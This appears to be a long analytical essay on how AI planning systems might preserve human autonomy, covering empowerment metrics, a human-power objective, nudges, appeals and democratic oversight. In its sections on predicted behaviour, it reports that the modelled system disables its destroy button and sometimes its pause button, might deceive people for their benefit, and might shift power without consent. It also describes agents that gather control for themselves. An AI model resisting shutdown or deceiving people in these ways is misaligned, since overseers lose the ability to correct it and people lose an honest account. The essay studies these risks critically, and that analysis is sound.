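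All three designs need a numerical measure of autonomy. The number of job vacancies is a poor measure, because a vacancy adds little to the autonomy of a nurse who has a one in ten chance of getting the job. Researchers have tried measuring how much people's actions affect the world and, more recently, how many different goals people could reliably attain. The second kind of measure is called a human power metric.

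### Measuring control

The older measure comes from research on animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, noticed that a bacterium near sugar, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money all have more options than their neighbours, and looked for one quantity that would describe all three cases. They defined empowerment as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next few actions and what it later senses. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and they took the maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

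Suppose the nurse can send one of four application forms. If each form reliably leads to a different post, her empowerment is 2 bits, because her post shows which of the four forms she sent. If the forms reliably lead to only two different posts, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the office assigns her post at random regardless of which form she sends, her empowerment is zero.

Measuring empowerment requires no information about what the agent wants, which makes the measure easy to apply but also limits it. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Both the flash and the eyes add to its empowerment, even if the flash is useless. The measure also excludes control that the agent never perceives, so a resident whose complaint changed a bus route would gain no empowerment if she never found out.

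In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani turned the measure into a guide for how robots should behave around people. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without guessing what the person wanted. Their method beat earlier ones on synthetic tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

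A version for programmers has had a small trial with real people. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method chooses training examples from human-written code, keeping the longest continuation whose combined probability under a language model stays above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1/4 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the running products are 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.11, so the assistant learns to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

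Eighteen people compared it with a strong conventional assistant, and 78% preferred it. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. An assistant that does less can evidently be more useful, at least when its users know what they are trying to build.

But predictable choices can be important, and people's firmest commitments, such as their religion, are often their most predictable choices. These assistants use effective empowerment, which measures the information in what a person actually does rather than in what she could do. If the nurse would pick the children's hospital every time, her choice carries no information, and a planner could take it away without lowering her score.

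Maximising one person's empowerment can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user and a bystander moving around a small grid while an AI assistant shifted boxes to help the user. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another guessed the user's goal and helped with that. Each row of the table shows how often, across 100 layouts, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

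| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Guessing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant did not have to be hostile to hinder the bystander. In one layout, it stopped on the spot the bystander was trying to reach. In another, it left the bystander trapped behind a box because the user never needed that corner. The goal-guessing assistant often froze the bystander, probably because it treated the bystander's movements as interference.

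Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the one-sided assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user attained fewer goals as a result. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about whom to favour.

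It matters even more whether the objective measures people's control or the machine's. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to increase their own empowerment by seeking situations from which they could carry out many skills. The agents gathered resources and, in the game Crafter, built a house. This shows that empowerment is no longer confined to tiny simulated worlds, but an AI city planner with this objective would accumulate control for itself.

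### From possible goals to a person's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures people's power by the goals they could attain, and combines it across a whole population. The AI system has a model of the world's possible states, the actions open to everyone in each state, and the probabilities of what happens next. It also has a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal. It never tries to infer which goals people actually have, because goals change and behaviour is a poor guide to them.

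A goal is a set of states, such as every future in which the nurse works at the children's hospital. Every possible state must fulfil at least one goal on the list.

The calculation starts with her capability to attain each goal, *C*. *C* is 1 if she has attained the goal. Otherwise, it is the average value of *C* one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. Suppose she has an 80% chance of getting the post each time she applies, and the discount factor is 0.95. With one attempt left, her capability is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With two attempts left, it is 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.76), or about 0.90.

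Heitzig and Potham justify this formula with six axioms. These require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, given how the person, the system and everyone else behave. Capability is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 only when they have reached it. Until then, it depends only on their possible capabilities one step later, and it rises continuously as those capabilities rise. If two situations share an outcome with equal probability, that outcome doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. Many formulas meet these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

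The next step combines a person's capabilities for all goals into individual power, measured in bits:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + *C*₃^ζ + …)

If four posts are the nurse's for the asking, each *C* is 1, so her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Here the axioms do most of the work:

| Axioms | What they force |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which capability. More capability always adds power. A goal whose capability stays the same doesn't affect a comparison. Unreachable goals add nothing. | A sum with one term per goal |
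| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one adds power. | Terms that grow faster than *C* |
| Discounting all capabilities equally changes no ranking. | Terms of the form *C*^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power in two independent parts of life adds up. | The logarithm |

ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them scores 0, because each outcome has a capability of 0.5 and log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0.

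Under the same setting, if the system assigns the nurse to one known post out of four, one capability is 1 and the others are 0, so her power is 0 bits. If a fair lottery assigns her, each capability is 1/4 and her power is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. She decides nothing in either case, but she scores 2 bits higher under a predictable planner than under a lottery. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 for this setting partly because it makes the scale symmetric, with full control of four outcomes at +2 bits and pure chance at −2. Predictability helps people plan, but it isn't self-government, and the hypothetical city would score higher if it replaced fair lotteries with predictable orders.

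### From one person to a population

The system next combines everyone's power into one aggregate figure:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

The number ξ, which must be positive, sets how much the formula favours people with little power. When ξ is 1 and all options are certain, each person's term is 1 divided by their number of options. People with fewer options therefore have larger terms, which lower *P*. The table compares two ways of dividing options between two people.

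| Options | Plain sum of bits | Sum of terms | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 16 and 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625 | about 0.83 bits |

Adding up bits favours the unequal division, while *P* favours the equal one. Giving the first person a million options instead of 16 wouldn't change the ranking under *P*, because the second person's term alone is already one half.

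Several of the axioms behind *P* are standard in welfare economics. Aggregate power depends only on individual power, regardless of who has which amount, and it rises when anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect how the situations compare, and neither does discounting everyone's capabilities equally. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises aggregate power. For a population of one, power in independent parts of life still adds up.

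Two further axioms are less common. The first is that adding a person with unlimited power must leave *P* unchanged, which keeps the formula focused on people who lack power. The second is that some losses to one person must be so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them. Given the other axioms, either this second axiom or the preference for equality is enough to produce the formula.

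Heitzig and Potham also prove a result about taking away a person's last bit of choice. Suppose everyone concerned has exactly two certain options, and the planner reduces one person to a single outcome. Gains to *k* other people can't compensate for this if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one person when ξ is 1. If the nurse loses her only choice, her term rises from 1/2 to 1, while a neighbour's term can fall by at most 1/2, so the total can't improve.

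The protection can fail with only two neighbours. If the nurse drops to one option and both neighbours rise to eight, the sum of the three terms falls from 1.5 to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, and *P* goes up. The neighbours don't have to be badly off. The planner could take away the nurse's last choice in order to raise 17 people from 16 options to 32, since each of their terms falls by 1/32, and the total fall of 17/32 is more than the 1/2 by which the nurse's term rises.

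ξ would have to be about 16.6 to protect one person against all the others in a city of 100,000 where everyone starts with two options. At that level the planner gives almost all weight to the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham connect their result with the idea of minimal individual rights, but at ordinary settings it works more like a heavy weight on one person's loss, which the gains of a large enough group can outweigh.

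### Time, risk and a soft maximum

A planner that looked only at the present could empower people today by using up what they will need tomorrow. The long-term measure, *L*, therefore combines present and future values of *P*:

*L* = −log₂ E[(2^(−η*P*₀) + γ2^(−η*P*₁) + γ²2^(−η*P*₂) + …)^ρ]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ makes later power count slightly less, η sets the aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty. With η and ρ at 1, and ignoring the discount, two years at 1 bit each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A year at 2 bits followed by a year at 0 gives 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse because a lower sum is better.

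The axioms for this step resemble the earlier ones. The value of a future depends only on its sequence of *P*, rises with each *P* in it, and is higher when the greater power comes sooner. Adding the same moment to the start of two futures doesn't change their ranking. Adding a final moment of unlimited power for everyone makes no difference, nor does delaying the attainment of all goals equally. When the future is uncertain, only the probabilities of the possible sequences matter. For one person and one step, independent parts of life still add up.

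These requirements leave three kinds of formula for time and three for risk. Some would reward a planner for concentrating power in one period or gambling with it. Heitzig and Potham choose the versions that penalise both because they want the system to avoid such behaviour.

Finally, the system only softly maximises *L*. It picks actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. An action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 2^β times as likely, so a β of 5 makes it 32 times as likely. The system is designed this way because the highest score may result from an error in the world model, or from some aspect of power that the formula misses.

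Soft maximisation also risks choosing worse actions when there are many of them. If the best action competes with 32 others that each score 1 bit lower, a system with a β of 5 picks one of the worse actions half the time. A higher β would prevent this but would make the system rely more on its own measure.

### What the system would probably do

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in small models, mostly with a single person. They find that the system avoids giving her long menus of options. Suppose she picks the right option from *k* with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1), where this β measures how reliably she chooses. The best menu then has about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about six when β and ζ are both 2. Three options would give her as much power as 1.9 options she could choose between without error. Six would give her 2.1, and twenty only 1.6, because she would often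 pick the wrong one. A system that maximised the older empowerment measure would keep adding options.

This fits Danaher's point about having too many options, but the number she is offered depends on how reliable the system rates her judgement. If it set her β at 1, it would offer two options. Residents rated as unreliable would get shorter lists, perhaps without knowing it, and people in poor districts could easily be among them.

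The system would also ask for confirmation. Suppose people press the wrong button 10% of the time and each step of delay is discounted by 1%. A person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the system obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice. It would still obey in the end, because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal.

Binding commitments help for a similar reason. In a model with one fully rational person, the system can never do better than to commit itself to what it would have done anyway, because the person can then plan around it. A nurse could safely give notice on her flat if the system had bound itself to hold a job for her in another town. If the system were kind but had made no commitment, she would have to guess what it would do next.

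The results for switching the system off are less reassuring. In the model, the system makes a person more powerful while it is running, and it can enable or disable one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently remove its help. It leaves the pause button working unless the button is likely to be used too often, so its incentive to prevent a pause grows as residents become more likely to want one. In one simulation, where the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without, the system disables both buttons if the chance of a pause is above about 1 in 11 per step.

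Other predictions are informed guesses. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to follow social norms that help people attain their goals and, in most cases, to divide resources equally. It would hand over something dangerous only if the person was unlikely to come to harm with it. It might also gain power inadvertently, for example by publishing research findings that only it could understand.

The system might also deceive people. When everyone would do better by cooperating but expects the others not to, false beliefs can increase what people are able to attain. For example, a planner might tell each of four neighbours that the other three had already paid into a shared fund. The current objective rewards such lies, but Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the system's own model predicts.

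The system could also move power between people, or from the present to the future, without asking anyone. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is undesirable, because it would happen only when it increased aggregate power. But people who lost power this way could protest only by whatever means the system left them. Legislatures also redistribute, sometimes for worse reasons, but people who lose from a tax can campaign against it.

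They propose another safeguard against dependence. Designers could make the system plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or starting to act against people's power. The system would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it. The city's residents would need that ability if they ever switched it off.

### The evidence so far

The only published experiment with this approach appears to be in an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which used a similar metric with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and β = 5. The experiment placed a robot and a simulated person in a small grid world, with a locked door between the person and a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out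 of the way.

The last step is the most informative, since a robot rewarded only for opening doors might have stayed in the doorway. But the experiment involved only one person, so it didn't test how the formula treats inequality. It also can't show whether the system would protect the weakest person in a group, deceive people for their benefit or redistribute their options. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings, and for independent researchers to look for failures. The 2026 paper announces a companion paper with larger tests, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

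Heitzig has also tried the idea informally by instructing a bot built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to increase human empowerment but not to maximise it. The bot mostly posted on Moltbook, a website where bots talk to other bots, and soon asked for an account on X so that it could reach humans. In online comments, Heitzig reports that the bot reasons well about its purpose but often says it is trying to maximise empowerment, despite the instruction not to. Heitzig isn't convinced that the bot's actions serve its purpose, and would prefer a system whose decision rule is programmed directly instead of learned.

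### A vote that lowers the score

The metric captures two parts of social autonomy reasonably well, since individual power covers people's options and aggregate power covers how those options are spread among them. It leaves out joint self-rule almost entirely, and can even penalise it.

Suppose the city votes on whether a toll should be $5 or $10. To work out what one resident can attain, the system averages over all the goals that other residents might have. With 100,000 voters, the two results may then look about equally likely whatever she does. Her capability for each is 0.5, so with ζ at 2 her power over this decision is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. If the system cancels the vote and announces a $5 toll, her capability is 1 for the $5 toll and 0 for the $10 toll, which gives 0 bits. Cancelling the vote therefore raises every resident's measured power by 1 bit.

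The arithmetic goes wrong because it treats each resident's fellow citizens as noise. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that this might be remedied by calculating the power of groups from what their members could attain together. A majority acting together could set either toll, so it has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. It would lose that bit if the system cancelled the vote, a loss that the individual calculation misses.

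They don't develop the idea, and doing so would be hard. Twenty residents can form more than a million different groups, and a group whose members disagree has no obvious set of goals. Someone would have to write a rule for combining the members' wishes, in effect a small constitution, before the calculation could start.

The metric also does not fully capture domination. It calculates capability from what the system will do, so the power to close every school does not lower residents' scores if the system is certain not to use it. Pettit's horse would score highly as long as its rider kept letting it go where it wanted. Binding commitments reduce this problem because they limit what the system can do as well as what it plans to do. But the system makes them only where they raise its own score, and residents have no right to demand one.

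### Whose goals, and how many?

The formula gives every goal the same importance. If Raz's man in the pit can reliably choose among 16 trivial things, he has 4 bits of power, while a free woman choosing between two careers has 1 bit from that choice. The formula would reflect the real difference between their lives only if the designers also listed the many things she could do outside the pit and described them in enough detail.

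That gives whoever writes the list a great deal of influence. If the list treats coffee at each of 14 cafés as a separate goal but has only one entry for leaving a violent husband, a planner can score better by opening cafés than by funding a refuge. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that designers could distort the result, by mistake or on purpose, by splitting some goals more finely than others. Their alternative is to count every possible state of the world as a goal. But a model that records each café and leaves out most of what happens at home would have the same bias, and it would be harder to see.

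Designers could instead weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle course between a system that ignores people's goals and one that tries to learn them. It would solve the problem of the cafés, but it would bring back adaptive preference. If a woman has given up hope of leaving, the system may learn that she doesn't want to leave and give the refuge little weight. Ignoring what people want protects those who have adapted their wishes to their circumstances, but it treats trivial and vital options alike.

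The numbers in the formula matter as much as the list. With ξ at 1, the planner prefers 4 options each to a division of 16 and 2. With ξ below about 0.69, it prefers the unequal division. The axioms require only that ξ be above zero, so they don't determine which preference is right. Designers also have to choose ζ, η, ρ, β and two discount rates. Residents could vote on these settings, but few people have a view on what values such as η should be.

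*P* also falls whenever the population grows, because each new person adds a term to the sum (unless that person has unlimited power). Adding a third person with 4 options to the equal pair lowers *P* from 1 bit to about 0.4, even if neither of the others loses anything. A planner that controlled housing permits would have a reason to keep families small and migrants out. Heitzig and Potham expect the same difficulties that welfare theory has over population and over who counts as human, but their formula already favours smaller populations.

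Since *L* counts power at every future moment, the planner also has some reason to discourage choices that close off later ones, such as taking a religious vow or spending one's savings on a boat. Capability includes the power to make these choices, so the system would eventually carry out an irreversible command. But people don't usually value a decision for the number of further decisions it leaves open, and they sometimes value it because it is final.

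### Power as a limit

Most of these faults do more damage when the planner maximises the measure, because it then keeps opening cafés to raise the score. If the planner only has to keep the measure above some level, it can pursue ordinary welfare and has no reason to inflate the measure beyond that level.

Heitzig and Potham offer a version of this in which an action is permissible only if the expected long-term outlook is at least as good as it would be if today's aggregate human power lasted forever. Within that limit, an AI system could help whomever it was working for. In the online comments, Heitzig sketches a similar design, in which a system first discards options that carry more than a small risk of reducing human power and then compares the rest on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and legality.

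Because this limit applies to the aggregate, the planner could still take away the nurse's last choice to benefit 17 better-placed neighbours. The limit would also take today's level of power as the standard, however low. A separate minimum for each person would protect her better. The city could require, for example, that every resident have at least two jobs, two schools and two flats open to them. It could check this without deciding how much a school is worth in bits, and the minimum would hold however many neighbours stood to gain from breaking it.

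A city short of flats may be unable to meet several strict minimums at once. Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint on long-term power could likewise leave a system with no permitted action. The designers would then need to rank the minimums, and joint self-rule has no obvious number to set as one. Residents' right to vote on the toll, or to switch the system off, is simpler to protect by putting it beyond the planner's control than by hoping that its loss will lower a score.

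## Can procedures protect autonomy where the objective does not?

A vote on the toll is one protection that is not part of the planner's formula. Others let people keep the final choice, challenge a decision, or help set the objective, and some divide the planning among several institutions. All of these protections work only if people use them.

### Steering people who can still refuse

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein helped popularise nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options. An employer nudges its staff, for example, by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they object. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that AI-powered "choice engines", which the law might authorise or require, could raise welfare while leaving people free to choose. They would supply missing information and correct for biases that lead people to harm their future selves.

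Suppose a nurse is choosing between two cars that she would keep for eight years. One costs $20,000 and uses $2,000 of fuel a year, and the other costs $23,000 and uses $1,200. She looks mainly at the price and prefers the first, although it would cost $36,000 in all and the second only $32,600. A choice engine could show her the totals and list the second car first. She would probably then choose the second and save $3,400, but she could still buy the first if she liked it more.

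This protects the options part of social autonomy with little loss of welfare, since only people who turn down the gain lose it. The protection is weaker where a choice affects others. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) allows that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of harms to other people, and a requirement takes the final choice away. Sunstein also denies that making people choose always respects them. An earlier Sunstein paper on choosing not to choose points out that many people would rather delegate decisions about health or pensions, and that overriding this wish is itself paternalistic. The 27% of participants who paid to avoid picking a lottery presumably wanted to delegate that choice too.

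Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, grants that choice engines may work but objects to their effect on people who use them for ten years. The better an engine performs, the more sensible it is to defer to it. People who defer get less practice at choosing, so the engine's advantage over them grows and they have even more reason to defer. They keep the right to refuse a recommendation but gradually lose the judgement to know when they should. The engine also has to distinguish a bias from a preference. If the nurse likes the first car's colour enough to pay $3,400 for it, a system that classes her choice as a mistake replaces her standard with its own.

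Cosmos Institute expects the loss to be uneven, because people who are used to deliberating will treat a choice engine as a source of information, while others will let it decide. If so, choice engines could preserve everyone's options but make people's ability to choose among them less equal.

Cosmos Institute's evidence includes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which secondary school students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice problems and 17% worse on a later exam without it. The experiment covered one subject over a short period, and a student copying an answer is not much like an adult choosing a car. But it shows that help can improve each piece of work while reducing what people learn from doing it.

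Habit can also make the right to opt out matter less than it seems to. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. They found that 86% took part, compared with 49% of those who had needed to sign up. Staff still had the same options, and most of the extra members were probably better off, but many were in the plan because they hadn't opted out rather than because they had chosen it.

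### An assistant that asks questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) sees danger in both refusing and accepting AI help. As life becomes more complicated, people who decide everything unaided may become ineffective, while those who let AI frame their choices may end up living by someone else's priorities. Koralus argues that large-scale nudging makes the second danger worse, partly because it interferes with how societies learn.

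Markets and science improve because many people try different things and respond to the results. A central system steers everyone by its current model of the world, so fewer people discover where the model is wrong. Koralus applies this to pensions. Employees whose pensions were tied to their final salary had little reason to learn about investing. When those schemes disappeared, people had to plan for themselves without much practice. Enrolling them automatically in index funds may suit present conditions, but leaves them just as unprepared for the next change.

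Personalised steering may improve individual choices, but it may also weaken joint self-rule, because citizens can't easily challenge a policy that looks different to each of them. Warning labels on sugary drinks have had little effect on people with poor self-control and more on people who didn't need them, and Sunstein suggests that AI could direct each warning to those it would help. Koralus replies that if one resident sees a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss or object to. A city could reduce this problem by publishing what its system recommended to which groups.

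Koralus's alternative is an assistant modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have faced the main questions about the view they hold without trying to convert them to a particular one. On this account, a judgement is a person's own if it would survive a suitable range of questions, a condition Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). Someone ordering dinner in a hurry might choose fish from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after an hour's thought. A banner about today's most popular dish could lead them to order something else for fear of missing out, a reason that wouldn't survive reflection.

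An assistant of this kind might ask the nurse whether she would still want the children's hospital if half her shifts were at night, and whether she had talked to anyone who worked there. It would not tell her which hospital suits her best. The assistant would have done its job even if she reached a conclusion that its designers would not have reached.

But questions can steer people too. An assistant that asks five questions about pay and none about colleagues will lead more nurses to choose the hospital that pays best. Koralus accepts that tutors' views guide what they ask, and proposes that users should own and control their assistants, keep their deliberations private, and choose among competing sets of questions drawn from different communities. These measures would spread the power to frame choices across many people, but wouldn't remove it.

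The proposal is conceptual, but the mathematics experiment offers some support. A third group of students used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, and teachers helped write the hints. These students did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about the same in the exam. The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't produce a lasting gain.

Questions take time, and people who only want a decent dinner shouldn't have to justify their choice. Koralus therefore asks only that people respond to good questions when they come up. A nurse who has finished a twelve-hour shift may still ask the assistant to skip the questions and pick for her. Refusing would be paternalistic, but an assistant that always agrees becomes a choice engine.

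### Reasons, appeals and human review

The rights to receive reasons, to appeal and to obtain human review apply once a system has decided. European Union law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or because the person consented, they can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even when a bank employee formally refuses the loan.

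These rights protect individuals' options and make decisions easier to question, but few people use them. In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or about 306,000. Software played a part in only some of these decisions, but the figures show how few mistakes an appeals system may correct even when most appeals succeed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 2.8 million denials that nobody appealed were probably sounder on average. But if only one in five of them was wrong, the system missed about 565,000 mistakes, nearly twice as many as it corrected.

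If staff reviewed every decision, institutions would not have to rely on people to complain. Poland tried a version of this from 2014, when its job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases. Polish researchers found that this was partly because clerks lacked time, feared having to justify a change to a supervisor, and believed the computer was objective. The government abandoned the program in 2019 after the country's constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

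Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a call about child neglect. A technical fault caused the program to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other evidence, which a clerk who sees only the program's output cannot do.

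In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. He would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. The Allegheny case suggests that some human oversight could pass such a test.

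Careful review takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the city's system makes 10,000 decisions a week. Spending ten minutes checking each one would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 people working full time. If the city checks only the 500 decisions that residents dispute, two people can do it, but confident and well-informed residents will get most of the corrections. Checking a random sample of the rest would at least show how many errors nobody reports. The city also has to use the results to correct the rule itself, because individual appeals against Robodebt succeeded for years while the scheme kept making the same mistake.

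A right to opt out can fail even if the office grants every request. The *Prices of Autonomy* tournaments suggest that people lose more by ignoring shared AI advice when more of the others follow it. A resident who rejects the housing system has no real alternative if it controls every flat. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds a psychological version of this problem, in which a platform makes people feel they would lose a lot by leaving, or an AI delegate serves someone's stated aim while reducing their ability to revise it.

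The city could keep an alternative open by accepting a lower average benefit to residents. Suppose a flat assigned by the system is worth 8 to a resident on average, and one found through ordinary applications is worth 6. Reserving a tenth of the flats for people who prefer to apply would lower the average by 0.2, to 7.8, or by less if those people value choosing. It would also let the city compare its system with ordinary applications. But the reserved flats would protect nobody if residents had to give up their school place or medical care to apply for one.

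### A say over what the system maximises

Joint self-rule also requires a say over the rules. Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried putting an AI system's rules to a vote in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four people played an investment game online, in which one player usually had more coins than the others. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the four.

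Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poorer players have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three familiar ideas of fairness imply different ways to divide it.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

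The researchers trained the AI to design a rule that would win votes, without telling it which rule was fair. For training, they used simulated players that imitated how people had played and voted. Real players then tried the AI's rule and one of the three others, and voted between them. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three. It was closest to the last rule in the table, but it gave almost nothing back to rich players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Players also preferred it to the decisions of people the researchers had trained to divide the fund.

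The experiment shows that designers don't have to choose the weights in a welfare function themselves. But the players could only vote between two rules that other people or a machine had written. They couldn't propose a third or discuss what they owed one another. Koster and colleagues warn that a system designed to win majority support may treat a minority badly, and they add that their results don't support government by AI without human involvement.

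A second DeepMind project gave people a larger part in writing the proposal. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how free discussion can make decisions legitimate. Small groups considered questions such as whether Britain should lower its voting age.

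1. Each member writes a private opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select a few.
4. The members rank the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

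More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Members' views moved closer together, and the revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticisms instead of simply repeating the majority's opinion. The result also held in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people selected to resemble the British population.

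The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the 56% figure doesn't show how the system would compare with a skilled chair. The system doesn't check facts, and the group members never spoke to one another. They also had nothing at stake, whereas a real toll would leave some of them paying more. But one system can serve thousands of small groups at once, and no city could afford enough human mediators to do that.

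Other trials of public input have been advisory. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. In 2025 about 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed their area's future online and cast more than a million votes on one another's proposals, which AI helped to summarise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of over 1,000 people worldwide with the company's rules for its models. OpenAI found that people largely agreed with the rules, and adopted some changes where they didn't.

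In each case, the organisers decided what to do with the answers. Slater's test of authorisation, that a society's consent must be regular and informed, would require more. The city's residents would need scheduled votes on the system's objective, proposals they could understand, and results that its operators had to follow. This would take up residents' time and sometimes reduce their welfare, since a majority may pick a worse objective than the experts would.

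The procedure would also weaken if most residents stopped paying attention. If only 5% of them still voted in ten years, and the rest let AI assistants fill in their ballots from past behaviour, the city would still record the result as the residents' decision, although few of them had decided anything. The second model in the Habermas Machine could already fill in ballots this way, because it predicts how people would rank statements. Tessler and colleagues used it to select drafts and left the final ranking to the participants.

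### Many institutions in place of one

If several institutions shared the planning, residents wouldn't have to win every argument about a single objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems* (2021), Sebastian Benthall and Jake Goldenfein argue that an AI system can be only as ethical as the purpose of the organisation that operates it. Privacy law, competition law and fairness rules are based on the assumption that individuals deal with organisations no cleverer than themselves. AI lets large companies understand and predict people far better than people can understand the companies, and the companies mostly use it to benefit their shareholders. Benthall and Goldenfein don't think giving each individual more rights will correct this, so they suggest that people form associations with purposes of their own, such as a cooperative that manages the information its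 members receive and give out.

Nurses in the hypothetical city could form a cooperative that held their records of shifts, pay and injuries and decided what the city's planner could see. It could use its own AI system to find out which hospitals were understaffed, and withhold data until the planner agreed to limit night shifts. A single nurse who kept her records private would only get a worse match. Some cooperatives already work on similar principles. MIDATA in Switzerland stores members' health data, lets them decide which research projects may use it, and gives them a vote in running the organisation.

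Such a cooperative would increase joint self-rule among its members and give them bargaining power outside it. The city would lose some coordination, because a planner with only part of the data will miss useful exchanges. Autonomy could also become less equal, since nurses have skills the city needs and can bargain harder than unemployed people. If hospitals began hiring only through the cooperative, nurses could not leave it without losing access to hospital work, and its committee would have much the same power over them as the planner had.

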